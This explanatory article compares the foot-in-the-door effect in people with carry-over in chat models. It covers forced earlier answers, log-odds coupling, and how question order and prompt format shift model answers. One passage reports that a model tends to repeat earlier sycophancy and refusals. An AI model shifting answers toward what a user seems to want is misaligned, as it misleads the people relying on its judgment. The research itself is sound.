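# How a chat model's earlier answers in a conversation shift its later ones

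## What the foot-in-the-door effect is, in people and in chat models

The foot-in-the-door effect is a finding from social psychology that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. The name refers to door-to-door sellers, who have a better chance of making a sale once they have a foot inside the door. The best-known demonstration is a pair of experiments by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in California in 1966. Psychologists have since debated how strong the effect is and why it happens.

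A similar question arises for chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When someone asks a model whether it agrees with ten opinion statements in one conversation, its input for each answer after the first includes its earlier answers. If it agreed with the first nine statements, is it more likely to agree with the tenth than it would have been in a new conversation? The evidence is mixed. Earlier answers clearly affect later ones, but they do not always make agreement more likely, and the effect is hard to measure partly because it is hard to decide what to compare.

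### The experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser reported both experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure*. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of that paper for psychology teachers, gives the designs and percentages and identifies a detail that popular retellings get wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers picked 156 women in Palo Alto from the telephone directory. A caller from a "California Consumers' Group" asked one group to answer a few survey questions about household soaps, and then asked the questions. He asked a second group to take the same survey, but once they agreed, he told them he was only lining up respondents and would be in touch if needed. He described the organisation and its survey to a third group without requesting anything. Three days later, he made a large request of all three groups and of a control group that had received no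 earlier call. He asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

In the other experiment, the famous one, researchers went to every third or fourth house along blocks in Palo Alto and made one of four small requests. They asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, and the subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request each house had received, asked whether the residents would have a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yard for seven to ten days. The final analysis covered 105 women and 7 men.

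| First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| **Household products visit** | |
| Survey request, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Survey request, no questions followed | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organisation, no request | 27.8% |
| No first contact | 22% |
| **Large safe-driving sign** | |
| Small safe-driving sign | 76% |
| Beauty sign, or either petition | 47% |
| No first contact | under 20% |

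The group that only heard about the organisation came out about six points above the control group, so familiarity with the caller explains little of the 31-point gap in the top row. People asked to sign a petition about the beauty of California accepted the ugly sign more than twice as often as people nobody had approached, even though the petition had no obvious connection to road safety.

These percentages include everyone the researchers first approached, whether or not they agreed to the first request. In the telephone experiment, about two thirds agreed to the survey, and nobody who refused it later accepted the visit. So roughly 79% of the women who agreed to the survey also agreed to the visit (52.8% divided by two thirds). That figure isn't comparable with the control group's 22%, because the control group still includes women who would refuse any caller. Freedman and Fraser avoided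 this problem by comparing whole groups. For the sign experiment, they did not report how many people agreed to the small request, only that the groups did not differ much. Macmillan Learning found no basis in the paper for the common claim that nearly everyone agreed.

### How large the effect is, and when it fails

Later work found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, pooled the studies then available and found a correlation of 0.17, under the best conditions, between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one. If the groups are of equal size and half of all participants agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58.5% of those who received the small request first agree, compared with 41.5% of those who didn't. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with more than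 56 in the sign experiment.

The same meta-analysis also narrowed down when the effect appears. The topic had to be prosocial, meaning a good cause of some kind. The time between the two requests made no difference, but an incentive offered with the small request did. (For the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, where the requester opens with something so large that people refuse and then asks for less, the correlation was 0.15, and there the delay had to be short.)

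Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013 (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. They noted that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. Overall compliance fell between 2003 and 2013, which may partly explain the 2013 result. People are now reluctant to let strangers search their cupboards, and when hardly anyone agrees, there is little room for a difference between groups. The 2013 result is therefore stronger evidence against this procedure reliably producing the effect than against the effect itself.

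The technique sometimes reduces compliance. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the large request either immediately or two days after the small one, and had either the same person or someone new make it. Compliance fell below that of a control group when the same person made the second request immediately, and rose above it in the other three conditions. This seems to conflict with the meta-analytic finding that delay is irrelevant, but both can be true, because an average over many studies can hide an effect of delay that occurs only when the requester stays the same. The result is relevant to chat models because the same user makes another request immediately in nearly every conversation with one.

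### Two explanations

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant one request may come to see themselves as helpful or public-spirited. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed the idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's. For example, someone who signs a petition without being pressured may conclude that they support good causes. This slight change in self-image would then make them more likely to agree to a larger request.

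Burger and Caldwell's (2003) experiment in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* fits this account well. They paid some participants one dollar to sign a petition about homelessness and gave others nothing. The paid signers were less likely to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a canned food drive. The dollar gave them a reason to sign that had nothing to do with their character, so signing was weaker evidence of what they were like. The same reasoning can explain the incentive effect in the 1984 meta-analysis.

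In an article separate from the replication, Dolinski raised a difficulty for self-perception theory, which seems to assume that little happens to people between the two requests. His two simple studies showed that people ordinarily receive several requests a day, and grant some and refuse others. It is unclear why agreeing to display a three-inch sign should matter more than two weeks of those other requests.

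The rival explanation is that people want to be consistent. They find it uncomfortable to act against a position they have taken, or to be seen doing so. Their self-image doesn't have to change; they only have to remember the commitment and sense that refusing would conflict with it. This explains the 76% for the matching sign more easily than the 47% for the beauty petition, because a person can sign that petition and decline a road-safety billboard without contradicting themselves. Self-perception explains the petition result better, provided that the self-image is broad.

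Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and several meta-analyses and concluded that at least six psychological processes can be at work, including self-perception and consistency. Another is reactance, the urge to resist pressure, which lowers compliance. Burger argues that whether the technique works depends on how these processes combine in a given procedure. This theory is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any result fits some combination.

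### How a chat model comes to have earlier answers

A person can remember their first answer two weeks later, whereas a chat model has only the text of the conversation to draw on.

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains how a conversation becomes such a sequence. Software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for general instructions. Before every reply, a template turns the list into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each turn begins or ends. Developers built the chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B from the same base model, but the two use different markers, and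 each performs much worse with the wrong ones.

Suppose a user asks a chat model whether chess is a sport, gets the answer "Yes", and then asks whether chess is physically demanding. For the second reply, the model receives a single text containing any system instructions, the first question, the answer "Yes", and the new question, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Many formats add a final marker that opens a new assistant turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. The model then computes probabilities for the next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Nothing inside the model changes between the two questions, so the earlier "Yes" can influence the later answer only because it is in the text.

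The companies that sell access to models describe the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so a developer sends the full conversation with each request. OpenAI also treats each text generation request as independent. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their servers, which saves the developer from resending it but does not give the model a different kind of memory. OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier tokens as input when a developer links a new request to a stored response. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and whether that reasoning is included in later turns depends on the model and the settings, so a model may receive its earlier "Yes" without the reasoning behind it.

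The *history* is everything in the conversation before the current question, including both the user's messages and the model's replies. A *single-turn prompt* is a question that starts a new conversation.

Since the history is only text, anyone who assembles it can alter it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. In OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, messages with the assistant role count as the model's earlier output. The psychologists of 1966 could ask a resident to put up a small sign but could not decide the answer. With a chat model, the experimenter can write "Yes" into the model's turn in one conversation and "No" in another, and keep everything else the same. A reply written this way is a *forced answer*. It differs from a prefill, where the developer writes the beginning of the *current*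 reply and the model finishes it. Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation reject prefills, but the company's documentation still has developers write earlier assistant turns for its current models, so forced answers remain possible.

### Log-odds

To see whether a forced answer has an effect, an experimenter could ask the second question a thousand times and count. With open models there is a more direct way, which is to read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the answer begins. Researchers usually express the pair as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

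log-odds = ln( P(Yes) / P(No) )

Zero means the two answers are equally likely, a positive number means Yes is more likely, and a negative one means No is. If Yes has probability 0.6 and No has 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the log-odds are about 0.41. Log-odds of 1 mean Yes is about 2.7 times as likely as No, or 73% likely if those are the only two answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, adds up the probabilities of several ways to begin each word, in upper and lower case and with or without a space in front, so that trivial differences in spelling aren't counted as differences in opinion.

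The log-odds scale usefully does not flatten out near certainty, but this means that equal shifts can change the probability by very different amounts. A shift of 1 from even odds moves the probability of Yes from 50% to 73%. The same shift from log-odds of 4 moves it from 98.2% to 99.3%, which hardly any user would notice. A large effect in log-odds may therefore leave every answer unchanged.

### Two comparisons that can disagree

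The closest counterpart to the human effect compares a question with a history of agreement to the same question without one. A model shows the *foot-in-the-door pattern* when this difference is positive:

P(agree, after agreeing with related statements) − P(agree, asked alone)

Many experiments measure something else, the difference between two opposite histories:

P(agree, after agreeing with related statements) − P(agree, after disagreeing with them)

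When each history contains one forced answer and the experimenter works in log-odds, the second difference is called the *coupling*. It is the log-odds of Yes after a forced Yes minus the log-odds of Yes after a forced No. A positive coupling does not prove the foot-in-the-door pattern. Four invented models show why. Each agrees with a statement 60% of the time when a user asks about it alone.

| | Alone | After Yes | After No | After Yes minus alone | After Yes minus after No |
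|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 75% | 45% | +15 | +30 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | +20 |
| Model C | 60% | 50% | 30% | −10 | +20 |
| Model D | 60% | 50% | 70% | −10 | −20 |

Model A shows the classic foot-in-the-door effect. In Model B, an earlier Yes has no effect, and the entire 20-point gap comes from an earlier No lowering agreement. Its coupling is 0.41 minus −0.41, or about 0.81, which is sizeable even though the model shows no foot-in-the-door effect. In Model C, any earlier question on the topic lowers agreement, but an earlier Yes lowers it less than an earlier No. Starting with a small request would therefore backfire with Model C, even though its later answers lean towards its earlier ones. The gap between the two histories equals the rise from "alone" to "after Yes" plus the drop from "alone" to "after No", so you can't tell from the gap alone how much each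 part contributes.

All four models show *carry-over*, which is any effect of an earlier reply on a later one, in either direction. Model D shows *contrast*, the kind of carry-over in which giving one answer makes the model more likely to give the opposite one next time.

Comparing conversations with opposite earlier answers isolates the effect of the answer much better than comparing a conversation with a single-turn prompt. In Armstrong's design the two conversations differ in exactly one token, the answer, so any later difference must come from that token. A conversation with history differs from a single-turn prompt in more than the earlier answer, because it is longer, has already raised the topic, and has shown the model an example of a one-word reply. Any of these might change the next answer even if the earlier Yes had no effect. Freedman and Fraser had the same worry, so they included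 women who heard about the survey but received no request. The comparison with the question alone is still the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to ask questions together or separately. A study can serve both purposes by reporting all three conditions: an earlier Yes, an earlier No, and the question alone.

Forced answers also avoid the sorting problem from the telephone experiment. A model with left-leaning opinions will agree with one left-leaning statement and then with the next, whether or not the first answer influences the second. An experimenter who compared conversations in which the model happened to agree with ones in which it happened to disagree would mistake that stable leaning for carry-over. When the experimenter chooses the first answer, the leaning is the same in both groups of conversations. However, a forced "No" may be a reply the model would almost never have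 given, and its effect may differ from that of an answer the model reached by itself.

### Where the analogy is loose

The 1966 result was striking because the request grew from a three-inch sign to one that hid the front of the house. Much of the evidence on models involves no such growth. Armstrong asks yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding, and he asks every pair in both orders. Reversing Freedman and Fraser's requests would turn their procedure into something like door-in-the-face. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses questions from opinion surveys, such as whether only a few or many black people dislike white people. The conversation history records the model's earlier answer only as a letter, A or B. The researchers also swap which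 letter stands for which option, so that repeating a letter does not look like repeating an opinion. With these questions, it is unclear which answer would count as agreement or as the bigger favour.

A model also gives up nothing by answering such a question, whereas the California residents were giving up their time or the view from their windows. The closest human condition is perhaps the one in which the caller stopped as soon as a woman agreed to the survey. In that group, which includes the women who refused the survey, 33.3% accepted the visit, 11 points more than in the control group. When the caller went on to ask his questions, the gap from the control group was 31 points. If taking an action matters more than stating a position, experiments on stated opinions could miss most of what makes the technique work on people. They would then be little help in predicting the behavior of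 a model that has, for instance, already helped with a small part of a questionable task and is now asked to help with a larger part.

Timing and memory also differ. The effect might be stronger in models because residents had two weeks to forget a small sign, while a model's earlier reply stays in its context word for word, usually a few lines up. But the same user also makes the second request immediately, a combination that backfired in the study by Chartrand and colleagues. The human results are therefore not a firm basis for predicting even the direction of the effect in models. If a model does behave like Model A, that doesn't show it has a self-image or a wish to be consistent, because several quite different processes could produce the same pattern of answers.

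## Asking questions alone, in sequence or all at once

Someone who wants a chat model's view on ten related statements can start a new conversation for each one, which makes ten single-turn prompts. They can also give the statements one per turn in one conversation, with every answer kept in the history, which is a *sequential prompt*. Or they can put all ten in one message and ask for ten answers in one reply, which is a *block prompt*.

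Researchers ask models questions alone, in sequence or all at once, for different reasons. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) gave models three political orientation tests, with each item in isolation so that earlier context could not influence the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) put 143 prompts from the World Values Survey into a single conversation to check whether the answers were consistent with one another. *CAPE* (2025), which gives models personality tests, also keeps earlier questions and answers in the conversation history. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models as stand-ins for survey respondents, asked for answers to 68 items in one reply in its main runs.

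### What the model has read before each answer

Suppose there are five statements, and the model is about to give its answer to the third.

| Format | Statements in the text so far | The model's own answers in the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn prompt | The third | None |
| Sequential prompt | The first three | Two, each in its own turn |
| Block prompt | All five | Two, in the same unfinished reply |

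Carry-over can happen inside a single reply, so a block prompt does not necessarily avoid it. Even though the conversation contains no earlier replies, by the third answer the model is continuing text that already includes the first two.

The block prompt also contains the fourth and fifth statements, which the sequential prompt does not. So even the first answer in a block, which has no earlier answer to influence it, can differ from the answer to the same question asked alone. A model that writes out its reasoning first may work out all five answers before it gives any of them. Block answers also usually have to be in a numbered list or a data format such as JSON, while sequential answers are short replies given one at a time. Any of these differences could cause a gap between block and sequential results, so the gap does not measure the effect of history.

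Some designs fall in between. *Plausible but Not Valid* included runs with twelve separate prompts, one for each group of items that measure the same trait or attitude. Items could then influence each other's answers only within a group. The researchers consider this the closest match to a person filling in a questionnaire over several short pages.

### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether a model agrees that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. She also has four related statements about cars and public transport, worded so that supporters of the charge would probably agree with them. The percentages below are invented.

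| What comes before the target statement | Agreement with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Four unrelated statements, two answered Yes and two No | 55% |
| Four related statements, all answered Yes | 64% |
| The same four, all answered No | 48% |
| The same four, with the model choosing its answers | 60% |
| The same four, in a block with the target last | 52% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the earlier answers are forced answers, which the researcher writes herself. Subtracting the first row from the third gives the size of the foot-in-the-door pattern, 64 − 50 = 14 points.

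Five points of that increase have nothing to do with cars, since unrelated statements raise agreement by that much. The related statements and the Yes answers together account for the other 9 points. To separate their effects, the researcher needs the row with the No answers. The conversations in the third and fourth rows differ only in the answers, so the answers account for the entire 16-point gap between them.

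The table doesn't show how much of the 14 points comes from the Yes answers and how much from raising the topic. If a run of Yes answers raises agreement by as much as a run of No answers lowers it, each shifts agreement by 8 points. Agreement would then be 56% with the topic raised and no answers given, one point above the unrelated row. The 14 points would divide into 5 for having any conversation at all, 1 for the topic and 8 for the Yes answers. If No answers had no effect, raising the topic would instead lower agreement by 7 points, from 55% to 48%, and the Yes answers would add 16, for the same total of 14. To find out which is right, she would need another condition, such as the same related statements followed by replies that take no position.

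The last two rows show why a block prompt is a poor test of history: it can change which earlier answers the model gives. Suppose that chosen answers have the same effect as forced ones, and that when the model answers in sequence, it agrees with all four related statements in three quarters of conversations and rejects all four in the rest. Agreement with the target is then 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 48 = 60%. In the block it is only 52%, but this drop could occur even if the earlier answers had as much influence as before. In the block, the model reads the proposal to charge drivers before it answers anything. If it therefore agrees with all four related statements in only a quarter of replies and rejects them in the rest, agreement with the target is 0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 48 = 52%. A researcher who ran only the block and the single-turn prompt would see a gap of 2 points and might conclude that context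 hardly matters.

### The one comparison of all three formats

No published study seems to give a model the same related statements in all three formats and report whether agreeing with some makes it more likely to agree with another. The closest is a test by Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models. The package offers all three formats, named single-item, sequential and battery (the block prompt).

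The researchers had ten open models play the parts of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each model rated its feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). With three runs per person in each format, this came to 10,843,200 answers. Kreutner and colleagues then measured how far the answers were from those of the real respondents. For subpopulations defined by gender, race and ideology, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the model's ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the spread of the real ones. Lower is better. These are the distances for five of the ten models:

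| Model | Alone | In sequence | In a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.17 | 14.00 | 14.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 |

Asking the questions in sequence brought nine of the ten models closer to the human groups than asking each question alone, and asking them all at once did so for eight. Five models did better in sequence and five did better with all the questions at once. So for most models, having the questions share a context mattered more than the way they shared it. The average error for individual respondents changed much less. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 17.87 points alone, 18.23 in sequence and 17.67 all at once.

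We can't tell from this whether the foot-in-the-door pattern occurred. A model can move closer to human ratings by giving warmer or colder ratings, and no temperature rating counts as agreeing. The test also didn't include a condition like the unrelated statements in the invented example, so the earlier questions, rather than the earlier answers, may have caused some of the effect.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, suggest that earlier answers might help with this kind of task because a person's opinions are related. For example, someone's answer about the importance of religion is a clue to their view of same-sex marriage. A model that predicts each answer in a separate prompt cannot use its earlier predictions as clues. Carry-over that would distort a measurement of the model's own views could therefore be useful when the model is imitating somebody. Early mistakes could also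 affect later predictions, so Li and colleagues put the questions they expect to be easiest at the start of each block.

They tested their method on four large surveys with four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4.1. It cut token costs by more than half, ran 3.3 to 14 times as fast as asking one question per prompt, and was generally more accurate. But the questions in a block also share a larger pool of the person's known answers to other questions, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much the earlier predictions contributed.

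Many researchers will ask all their questions in one block simply because it takes less computation. For one simulated person and 16 questions, Kreutner and colleagues counted 723 input tokens in a block, 4,288 with separate prompts and 8,216 in sequence, where every new turn includes the whole conversation so far. The full run with Llama-3.3-70B took about an hour and a half in blocks and nine and a half hours in sequence. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the block as the default when the description of the simulated person is long, after checking that it performs as well as the other formats on the same model and task.

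### Medical ethics in two formats

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of moral judgments, measures more directly how answers change with the format. Models read about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a donated kidney. Patient B, unlike patient A, has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or eaten badly. The models rate how responsible B is for the behavior, for the illness and for missing out on the treatment. In another set of scenarios, which vary how much B knew about the health risks, the models also say whether the treatment should go to A, to B or to one of them by chance.

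The main experiment imitated a person taking part in a study. One conversation contained many scenarios, and the history stayed in place throughout. Hosseini and colleagues worried that answers about a smoker might affect later answers about a drinker, so they ran all 19 model configurations again with each question in a new conversation, along with the full text of its scenario. (The 19 came from 12 models, seven of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning.)

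Models left the decision to chance in 83% of cases in the long conversations and 64% in the single-turn prompts. On a five-point scale, they rated patient B's responsibility for the behavior at about 4.4 in the long conversations and 4.0 in the single-turn prompts. Ratings of responsibility for the illness were 0.21 points higher in the long conversations, while those for missing the treatment were 0.15 points lower. On four further questions with a seven-point scale, the average change was close to zero, though individual models' ratings shifted up or down by about half a point. No model's answers shifted in the same direction on every question.

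So history mattered, but it did not make the models more agreeable in general. The study's main conclusion also held in both formats. The models held patients responsible for their behavior but mostly refused to let this decide who got the treatment, whereas 67.6% of human participants gave it to patient A. A smaller result did depend on the format. The models' average rating of responsibility for the behavior almost exactly matched the human average (4.43 versus 4.42), but only in the long conversations. These are the fairer comparison, because people had also answered the scenarios one after another, but the match does not show that the models' standing opinions agree with people's.

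The cause of the jump from 64% to 83% is hard to identify. The published prompts ask for all the answers to a scenario in one JSON reply, so the long conversation was a sequence of small blocks. The question about who gets the treatment came first in each block, so the model answered it before rating the patient in that scenario. By then, the text already contained the next item, which says that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of patient B's behavior, and the model's choices in earlier scenarios. Either could have led the model to leave more decisions to chance. The first scenario of each conversation has the fairness statement but no earlier choices, so comparing it with later scenarios would help separate the two effects.

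A cleaner design keeps the current question the same and changes only what comes before it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) applied this to LLaMA-3.1-Instruct and found that the model tended to repeat its previous behavior. The tendency was stronger for refusals and sycophancy (shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want) than for hallucinations (making things up).

### A personality questionnaire, whole or item by item

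In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read a person's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person would. They tried both the whole questionnaire at once and one item per prompt, because a long prompt might exceed what a small model can handle or lead it to neglect individual items. The study used data from 125 users and tested four older models (GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). They also ran both formats without the posts to see what each model would answer by default.

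Each personality trait's score is the average of 12 answers and ranges from 1 to 5. The posts reduced the error most clearly in the block format. Llama's average error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 without the posts to 0.68 with them, and Mistral's for extraversion fell from 1.32 to 0.88. The reductions were generally smaller with one item per prompt. For example, GPT-4's error for openness fell from 0.58 to 0.50.

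The large gains started from very poor default answers, so they don't show that blocks help models understand people. Drawing agreeableness scores at random from a population distribution gives an average error of about 0.75, so Llama's default error of 1.33 was far worse than guessing, and with the posts it did only slightly better than guessing. Carry-over might explain some of the bad defaults. When a model answers 12 items separately, some of its errors may cancel out in the average, but if an odd early answer pulls later ones along, the errors add up instead. The study can't test this explanation, because it had no sequential format and didn't control the early answers. The block's advantage was also inconsistent. For several combinations of model and trait, the posts made almost no difference in either format, and for some they made the answers worse.

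### The order of the questions

If earlier questions or answers influence later ones, changing the order should change the results. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested this within a block of questions. A model answered 36 questions about media use as each of 1,141 invented Koreans, once in the questionnaire's order and once in a random order for each person. The average error against a real survey was 16.8 percentage points in the fixed order and 14.8 in the random one. For individual questions, the effect of order could be as large as that overall error. The researchers suspect that one answer collapsed in the fixed order partly because the question came straight after questions about streaming services and YouTube.

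Order can also change how strongly a model seems to care about something. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked about affordable housing near to and far from the respondent, in random order. One of its pooled estimates, θ, shifted with the order by 0.100 to 0.367 in four models. In people it shifted by 0.036, which was not distinguishable from zero. The overall effect of distance shifted by as much as 0.861 in Llama and 0.897 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers did not directly test the difference between models and people, so they do not conclude that models are more sensitive to order.

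The order of questions affects people's answers in some surveys. In September 1997, Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first.

| | Rated honest when asked about first | Rated honest when asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's, and an 18-point gap shrank to 3 points. Something else hardly moved at all. The share of respondents who called one of the two honest and the other not was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This is an example of the *QQ equality*, where QQ stands for "quantum question". For two yes-or-no questions A and B, define

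q = P(the two answers differ, A first) − P(the two answers differ, B first)

Under the equality, q = 0. Order can change how many people say Yes to each question, but not how often the two answers differ. The psychologists Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. In the model, answering one question changes the state that produces the next answer. Wang and other colleagues later found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

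*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, by Pilsung Kang, asks whether a chat model obeys the same rule, and what it would mean if it did. Much simpler processes than the quantum model also produce the equality. Suppose that the second answer copies the first with probability r, and that otherwise the respondent answers as if nobody had asked the first question. Let a and b be the shares who say Yes to A and to B when each comes first. The answers can differ only when no copying takes place, so

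P(the two answers differ) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so q is zero for any a, b and r. With r = 0.4 and Gallup's first-position figures, copying predicts 60.8% for Gore and 57.2% for Clinton when each is asked about second, very close to the real poll. It also predicts that 30% of respondents would answer the two questions differently, but only 22% did. Presumably many people who trusted one of the two already trusted the other, which this simple version of copying ignores. A chat model that satisfied the equality might therefore only be repeating its earlier answers.

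A violation could be more informative for the foot-in-the-door question. Suppose a Yes is copied more often than a No, and both copying rates are the same whichever question comes first. Kang shows that q then equals the copying rate after No minus the rate after Yes, multiplied by a − b. If the rates are 0.6 after Yes and 0.2 after No, Gallup's figures give q = (0.2 − 0.6) × (0.50 − 0.68) = 0.072. Finding this pattern across many pairs of questions would suggest that earlier agreement has more influence than earlier disagreement. The pattern would not appear in pairs where a and b are equal.

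### When the answers are nearly certain

Kang tested one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were survey questions with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, he recorded the model's probabilities for the answers to the first question, then forced each answer in turn and recorded its probabilities for the second. Multiplying each first-answer probability by the second-answer probabilities that followed it gives the probability of every combination, including ones the model would rarely produce by itself. He then repeated this with the questions in the reverse order.

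Thirteen pairs violated the equality by more than the 0.02 Kang had allowed in advance, and five satisfied it. But the probabilities were so extreme that we can learn little from either result about how the model answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points he measured. Kang calls such pairs *saturated*. When he asked the model to answer as a survey respondent from a given year, seven of the eight pairs he tried were still saturated.

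One of the five that satisfied the equality did so even though the order of the questions changed the answers. With question A first, the model answered Yes to both questions with probability 38.7% and No to both with probability 61.3%. With question B first, it always answered No to both. The order therefore changed the probability of a Yes to each question by 39 percentage points, but q was zero because the two answers always matched in both orders.

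The 38.7% averages the two ways of assigning the letters A and B to the options, and the choice of letters mattered a great deal. On one pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither. The verdict on the equality changed with the letters for four of the 13 pairs that used them. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found a related bias in 43 older models, which tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "A" on questions from a US census survey.

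Gallup's 50% for Clinton came from a population in which some people said Yes and others said No. A 99% probability from a model is more like the answer of one respondent who is almost sure, and asking that respondent again adds little. Kang therefore recommends checking for saturation before treating a model's probabilities as survey results, and routinely swapping the labels. He does not claim that chat models in general give saturated answers, since he tested only one model with one way of asking. *Written Once, Read Differently* suggests that order effects can come from model internals that vary with the model, its release and the system prompt, so other models may well behave differently.

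Comparisons of the three formats need to account for how often the model agrees with each statement when asked about it alone. If it agrees 99.5% of the time, earlier agreement can raise that rate by at most half a percentage point, however large the shift in log-odds. Statements it agrees with about half the time leave room for the rate to rise or fall.

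## How one earlier yes or no changes the next answer

Kang used forced answers on one small model and 18 pairs of questions. In a study dated November 2026, Armstrong applied the same method to 22 open models and 3,600 ordered pairs. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nineteen are *instruction-tuned*, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant. The other three are *base models*, which have only learned to continue text.

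The questions are about 120 things: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, such as lawyers and nurses. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category. The six for activities are whether the activity is a sport, a game, an art form, physically demanding, dangerous or mainly a hobby. Six questions make 15 pairs, and asking each pair in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs for each thing, or 3,600 in total.

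In the main version, Armstrong used the system prompt to instruct the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The conversation then contained the first question, a forced Yes or No, and the second question. Armstrong averaged the results over two system prompts that listed the words Yes and No in opposite orders, and he turned off the Qwen3 models' written reasoning. He used half of the 120 things to choose how to analyse the models' internal workings, and took his results from the other half.

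### The coupling of one pair

Coupling, again, is the log-odds of Yes to the second question (q2) after a forced Yes to the first (q1), minus the same after a forced No. Take "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?", with invented numbers. After a forced Yes, the log-odds of Yes to the hobby question are −0.5. After a forced No, they are 1.0. The coupling is −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5. To turn log-odds into a probability, use

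P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The model has a 38% chance of calling chess mainly a hobby if it has already said that chess is a sport, and a 73% chance if it has said that chess is not. The earlier answer therefore changes the probability by 35 percentage points.

### Negative couplings are common

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the question pairs had positive coupling. In those models, answering Yes to the first question usually made a Yes to the second less likely than answering No did.

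| Family | Pairs with positive coupling, by model size in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5: 71%; 1.5: 18%; 3: 33%; 7: 44%; 14: 16%; 32: 20%; 72: 36% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6: 100%; 1.7: 44%; 4: 52%; 4 (later release): 12%; 8: 45%; 14: 41%; 32: 47% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8: 19%; 70: 36% |
| Gemma-2 | 9: 56%; 27: 47% |
| Mistral | 7: 48% |

These percentages count every pair equally, however small its coupling. When Armstrong asked each question on its own, the model gave one answer to the second question with a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs, so many couplings could change the log-odds without changing the answer. In 21 of the 22 models, the probability of Yes changed by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points between the two conversations, ignoring direction.

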